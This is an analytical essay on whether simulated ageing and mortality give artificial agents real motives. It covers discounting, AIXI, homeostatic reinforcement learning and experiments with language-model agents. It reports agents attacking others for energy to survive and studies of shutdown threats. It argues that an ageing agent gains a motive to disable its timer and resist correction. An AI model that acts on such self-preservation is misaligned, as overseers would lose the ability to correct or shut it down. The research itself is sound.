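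It is also unclear who would receive the money. A run in which the model chooses a payment in 117 days usually ends within minutes. The stored model may still exist on the payment date, but it has no use for the money. The answers therefore make the most sense as advice to a user or as guesses about an imagined person. The smaller models do not even imitate one person consistently. Opus 4.7 may have learned a stable rule that favours waiting for larger rewards. That would be a real tendency in its answers, but it would not show that the model cares about its own future.

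A better test would use rewards that matter to the agent's task. For example, an agent could submit its work now for 80 points or wait a day for new data and get 100. The researchers would have to guarantee that the data would arrive, the run would continue and the agent had nothing else to do. If the agent still regularly took the 80 points, however the researchers worded the choice, that would be much better evidence of pure time preference than its answers about imaginary money.

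## Artificial creatures made to age and die

A user's deadline applies to one task and leaves the stored model unchanged. A designer could go further and make an artificial agent more likely to end, or less capable, the longer it runs. Some researchers hope such simulated ageing would give machines the stake in their own future that mortals have.

Whether that would count as real motivation depends on whether the agent behaves differently, whether it gains a new final aim (something it wants for its own sake) or only a new means to aims it already had, and whether the effect survives once the agent knows that its ageing is simulated. All the agents here can end, and unless an example adds another danger, they face only the one their designer sets.

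### What a chance of death changes

The simplest design gives the agent the same chance of death, $p$, at every step. This multiplies its discount factor by $1-p$. If $p$ is 5 per cent, an agent that did not discount before values a project that pays 100 units after 50 steps at 7.7 units, so it would rather take 10 units now. The agent becomes less patient, but it does not age in any useful sense, because it makes the same choice at step 1,000 as at step 1.

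Now suppose that the hazard rate starts at 0 and rises by 0.001 with every step. An agent of age $a$ then survives another $\tau$ (tau) steps with probability

$$\exp\left(-\frac{a\tau+\tau^2/2}{1000}\right).$$

| Age in steps | Hazard rate | Value of 100 units due in 10 steps | Value of 100 units due in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.1 | 28.7 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 77.9 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 57.7 | 2.4 |
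| 100 | 0.10 | 35.0 | 0.2 |

A new agent starts the 50-step project, but one older than about 21 steps takes the 10 units instead. At age 50, the agent faces roughly the same immediate danger as one with a constant 5 per cent risk, but it values the project at 2.4 units, compared with 7.7 for the constant-risk agent, because its danger will keep growing. It becomes less patient with age, the opposite of the bird that learned from quiet days.

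The agent still finishes what it begins. By the time the agent reaches age 30, a project it started when new is 20 steps from completion and worth 45 units, so the agent would no longer accept an offer of 10. Aging multiplies all its remaining weights by the same number, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency.

Ageing also gives an agent more reason to do long tasks first. Suppose a new agent has a 40-step task worth 100 units and a 10-step task worth less. With the rising hazard, it should start with the short task only if that task is worth more than about 24 units. With a constant hazard and the same average lifespan, the threshold is about 16 units.

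Declining ability can set a deadline even for an agent that never dies. If a robot's grip weakens by 1 per cent a day and opening a valve takes 70 per cent of the grip's original strength, the robot has to open the valve by day 35. After that, it will still exist but will be too weak to do so.

Simulated ageing can therefore change behaviour a great deal, but it gave none of these agents a new goal. Scheffler argued that limited time makes people set priorities. It does the same for these agents, but their priorities all serve the reward they were already pursuing.

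### Why the sign of the rewards matters

An agent's wish to stay alive depends on its rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this in AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learner, and in a related agent that already knows how its environment works. In AIXI, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and his co-authors interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, the chance of death is 5 per cent. The shortfall can differ from step to step, so the model can represent any pattern of danger, including one that rises with age.

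They prove that such an agent behaves as though death were a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, even though its designer never specified that reward. Death is therefore the worst outcome when all other rewards are positive, so the agent avoids it, and the best when they are all negative, so the agent seeks it.

Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and receives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Staying alive is worth $0.5/(1-0.9)$, or 5, and dying is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to die. Subtracting a constant normally leaves preferences unchanged because it lowers the value of every plan equally, but a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from. The designer can prevent the reversal by modelling death as a state and subtracting 1 at every step there too. Death is then worth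 −10, and the agent avoids it again.

Simulated ageing could backfire. Programmers often subtract 1 unit of reward per step to make an agent finish quickly. If a task takes 30 steps and finishing it brings no bonus, an agent that breaks down at step 5 loses 5 units instead of 30. A rising chance of death therefore improves the agent's expected score and gives it no reason to work faster.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safeguard, because an agent that preferred to stop existing would destroy itself once it became able to, instead of improving itself without limit. They concede that a suicidal agent would pose different dangers.

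A learning agent might also fail to discover that it is at risk. Suppose it initially considers two possibilities equally likely, that every step carries a 5 per cent chance of death and that it is completely safe. After it survives 50 steps, Bayes's rule lowers its belief in the danger from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. Only its own death could prove the danger real, and it can't learn from that. Martin and his co-authors prove that, whatever the true risk, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its actual course of action approaches zero if it keeps surviving. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

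An agent that has to infer its ageing from its own survival may act less urgently as it grows older. To act with any urgency, it has to know its ageing schedule, see similar agents die, notice its own abilities declining, or have habits that training has shaped over many earlier lives.

### Bodies that need looking after

Advocates of mortal machines usually want them to have more than a time limit. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent has internal states, such as its energy or temperature, and earns reward by keeping them close to a set point. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) calls the distance from the set point the agent's "drive". If the drive at step $t$ is $d_t$, the reward for that step is $d_t-d_{t+1}$.

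An agent that is 10 units short of water and drinks 6 therefore earns 6 units of reward. If it had not been thirsty, the same drink would have earned it a reward of −6. One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. An agent short of 3 units of food and 4 of water has a drive of 5, measured as a straight-line distance. Eating the missing food lowers the drive only to 4, so the meal earns 1 unit of reward, compared with 3 if the agent had not been thirsty.

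Such an agent does have a final aim that a timer would not give it, but the aim comes from the reward and not from mortality. A designer could give the same reward to an agent that cannot die. Nor does the reward guarantee urgency. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an agent that is 10 units short of water earns 10 in total whether it drinks now or in 100 steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$, and provided the agent eventually reaches its set point, the total is

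$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t(d_t-d_{t+1})=d_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t d_{t+1}.$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1, the agent maximises its reward by keeping its discounted future deviations as small as possible, so it should drink soon. If $\gamma$ is 1, the last term disappears and delay doesn't reduce its reward, unless the agent might die of thirst first. Yoshida and colleagues accordingly note that their proof of optimal behaviour requires discounting. A designer could also make the agent hurry by penalising it for its thirst at every step, much like the continuing pain of a toothache.

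These agents work, at least in simple worlds. In one simulation that Yoshida and colleagues describe, an agent learned to shiver when it heard a bell that predicted cold, which kept its average temperature near the set point. Others learned to move their whole bodies in search of food, and researchers have also tried the method on a robot. The agent in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) also learned behaviour that helped it survive. These results show that a homeostatic reward can produce such behaviour, but they leave open what the prospect of death adds.

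The agent in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) has a "vulnerable" body, which comes closer to ageing because the agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. A small shortfall can therefore be urgent before it is dangerous, since the agent may soon be too weak to correct it.

### The hope that mortality brings purpose

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that vulnerable, mortal machines would adapt better to new situations and could come to care about others. By mortal, they mean that the agent can reach an end from which it cannot recover and after which nobody resets it. In most simulations, "death" only ends an episode, and the program then resets the agent and its world. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) adopts the same distinction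 for an agent whose body steadily declines, but tests it with only one fixed configuration in one scripted world.

The best support for their view comes from agents that try to keep as wide a range of future actions and states open as they can. Death leaves them no options, so they avoid it without any explicit reward for survival. They go straight to food when their energy is low and wander when it is not. Their urgency grows as death approaches, though staying alive is still a means to having more options.

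Christov-Moore and colleagues cite an experiment in which two agents both had to keep their bodies in balance to survive. Agents did not help their partner when they could only see its condition. They helped only when the researchers counted the partner's deviations from balance as part of the agent's own drive. Survival was at stake in both versions, so the care came from the change in the reward rather than the need to survive.

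Other proposals tie an agent's survival to its hardware, so that copies cannot save it. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) describes software that cannot be separated from the physical system that runs it, and whose knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

Their strongest argument for this is about energy. In ordinary computers, moving data between a processor and memory on another chip uses nearly 100 times as much power as calculating with the data. A machine that calculates inside its memory avoids most of that energy use. This would be a good reason to build such machines even if they had no motives.

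Ororbia and Friston also suggest that a finite life gives an agent purpose, but here they offer no experiment, only a framework that draws on philosophical writing about human death. Ferrero's objection to Scheffler, that the closing of opportunities matters more than death, also applies to machines. A program that cannot leave its hardware need not age. Like the hydra, it could face the same small risk of failure every year, although a single accident could end it because it has no copies.

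In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) propose a "mortal agent" whose only built-in goal is to keep its body in balance. They would give it a neural network with memory and train it to adapt quickly to new worlds. They expect it to develop curiosity and an internal model of its surroundings because both would help it stay alive. They offer a hypothesis and a sketch of a design, but no results. In *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, Kelkar (2021) calls the effort to postpone death one of the forces behind human creativity and industriousness, but leaves open whether machines would need it. Kelkar does not present a working agent either.

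### Language models that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025 as agents in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. An agent used 1 or 2 units of energy per step, gained 50 from each piece of food, and died if it ran out of energy. The researchers did not tell the agents to survive, but did tell them that they could die and that they could "attack and kill" others for energy.

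In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The researchers then repeated the test with one extra sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack after the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
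| The other five | 0% | 0% |

One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only 33 per cent of the time when the path crossed poison that would kill it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions.

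Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts and that larger models are more aggressive. The second claim fits their results badly, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. The reported averages and spreads also imply only six trials of each kind, so GPT-4o apparently attacked in five trials without the extra sentence and in one with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

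The treasure test is also ambiguous. Even the models that always complied advanced only about 7 steps with poison present, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, which suggests that the poison killed them on the way. An agent whose only goal was the treasure would have had no reason to take a path that would kill it before it got there.

The main rival explanation is that the models were imitating people. Many human stories have starving characters who fight, share or sacrifice themselves, and a model that has learned to continue such stories may produce the same behaviour when its instructions describe a similar scene. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human text, and say it is unclear whether the models form real goals or only match patterns. *The Energy Society* (2026), which introduces another survival simulation, treats language models as imitating the human behaviour in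 their training data. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under threat to a human-like self-preservation trait in the models, but acknowledges that evidence of any inherent personality is still hard to find.

Imitation also explains the effect of the extra sentence more easily. Masumori and Ikegami read GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a real instinct. But the sentence did not change the agent's energy or what would happen when it ran out. An agent that wanted to keep running would have had the same reason to attack, whereas a model continuing a story had been given a different kind of story. Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady 50 per cent fits this explanation less well, though a change could easily go undetected in six trials.

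Running out of energy is more like starving than ageing, because an agent that finds food can go on indefinitely. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents also have a fixed lifespan of at most 100 steps, and the program shows them how much of it remains. They traded energy, left notes for others and had offspring, and one announced that it was reproducing "to continue my legacy". The experiment cannot show what ageing contributed to any of this, even the remark about legacy, because every version included a lifespan.

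Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, also set a maximum age for simulated hunter-gatherers to represent the effects of aging. They told every agent to value survival and reproduction. They noticed that a purely selfish agent, even with a limited lifespan, would have no interest in having offspring, so they wrote that interest into the selfish agents' instructions.

### When the agent knows

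Simulated ageing can have real effects. If a timer will delete the only copy of a program on Friday, the loss is just as great even if the program can detect that an engineer set the timer. Similarly, a fund on Rosenwald's plan has to spend its money before its closing date, even though the donor chose that date.

If a rational planner is falsely told that it ages, the effect ends when it learns the truth, and the 50-step project is again worth 100 units to it instead of 7.7. Context anxiety worked similarly, since the model's haste depended on where it believed the limit was.

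A homeostatic reward is different because it does not depend on a belief about death. An agent that learns why its designer made it thirsty still earns reward by drinking, just as people who know how hunger evolved still want lunch. So learning the truth should remove an effect that comes only from a false forecast, but an effect that comes from the agent's final aims can persist.

Threats are a rough test of whether language models care about their own end. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked five models 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each. In one version, they told the model in an email that it would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all of 100 trials. In others, they offered a tip of a trillion dollars or threatened to kick a puppy.

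None of these prompts meaningfully changed overall accuracy. The shutdown email made two Gemini models worse because they sometimes replied to the email instead of answering the question. On individual questions, accuracy rose by up to 36 percentage points or fell by up to 35, but with only 25 attempts per question, some large swings would occur by chance.

*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that threats sometimes improve answers. It reports an enhancement rate of 12 per cent in policy evaluation, for example, but a vulnerability rate of 51 per cent. The threats concerned lack of time, demanding superiors and harm to other people, so the results do not show whether a model minds being shut down.

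The shutdown email is better evidence but still weak. A model already performing at its best could not improve, however strong its drive to survive, and it may not have treated the email as genuine. A more useful experiment would give two groups of agents the same world and rewards, but make only one group age. Both groups would choose between short and long projects. The researchers would then truthfully tell the ageing group that they had switched off its ageing timer, and check whether its choices came to match the other group's.

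### What ageing costs

The most obvious drawback is the loss of long projects. If people wanted the 100 units, an agent that hurriedly took 10 instead leaves them 90 short.

Agents also lose what they have learned when they die. If each agent lives for 100 steps and needs the first 20 to learn its job, it spends a fifth of its life learning. Passing on notes can reduce this loss, but in *TerraLingua*, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average when agents could read one another's notes and 2,251 when they could not, perhaps because they had less to think about. However, the agents without readable notes were more aggressive and helped one another less.

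Copying everything into a successor would save the knowledge, but an agent that cares only about whether the project is finished would then have no need to hurry.

The most serious drawback of ageing is that it gives the agent a motive to stop it. Suppose the agent earns 1 unit a step and faces a 0.1 per cent chance of accidental destruction at each step. It can expect to earn 1,000 units without a timer, but only about 20 with a timer that adds a 5 per cent chance of destruction at each step. It should therefore be willing to give up as many as 980 units to disable the timer, and finding a way to do so may be its most urgent task.

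Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they argue that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction more readily because they share people's priorities. They have not tested this. Any agent whose rewards are positive collects more of them the longer its timer runs, which suggests that it would accept correction less readily if it could reach the controls.

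A designer who only wants the agent to act quickly can build in a discount factor of 0.95 instead, which leaves no timer for the agent to disable. The agent would give up at most 0.4 units to remove the remaining 0.1 per cent danger, but it would still abandon long projects. A deadline on a single task avoids that problem too, because the agent hurries only the urgent task and can be patient about the rest.
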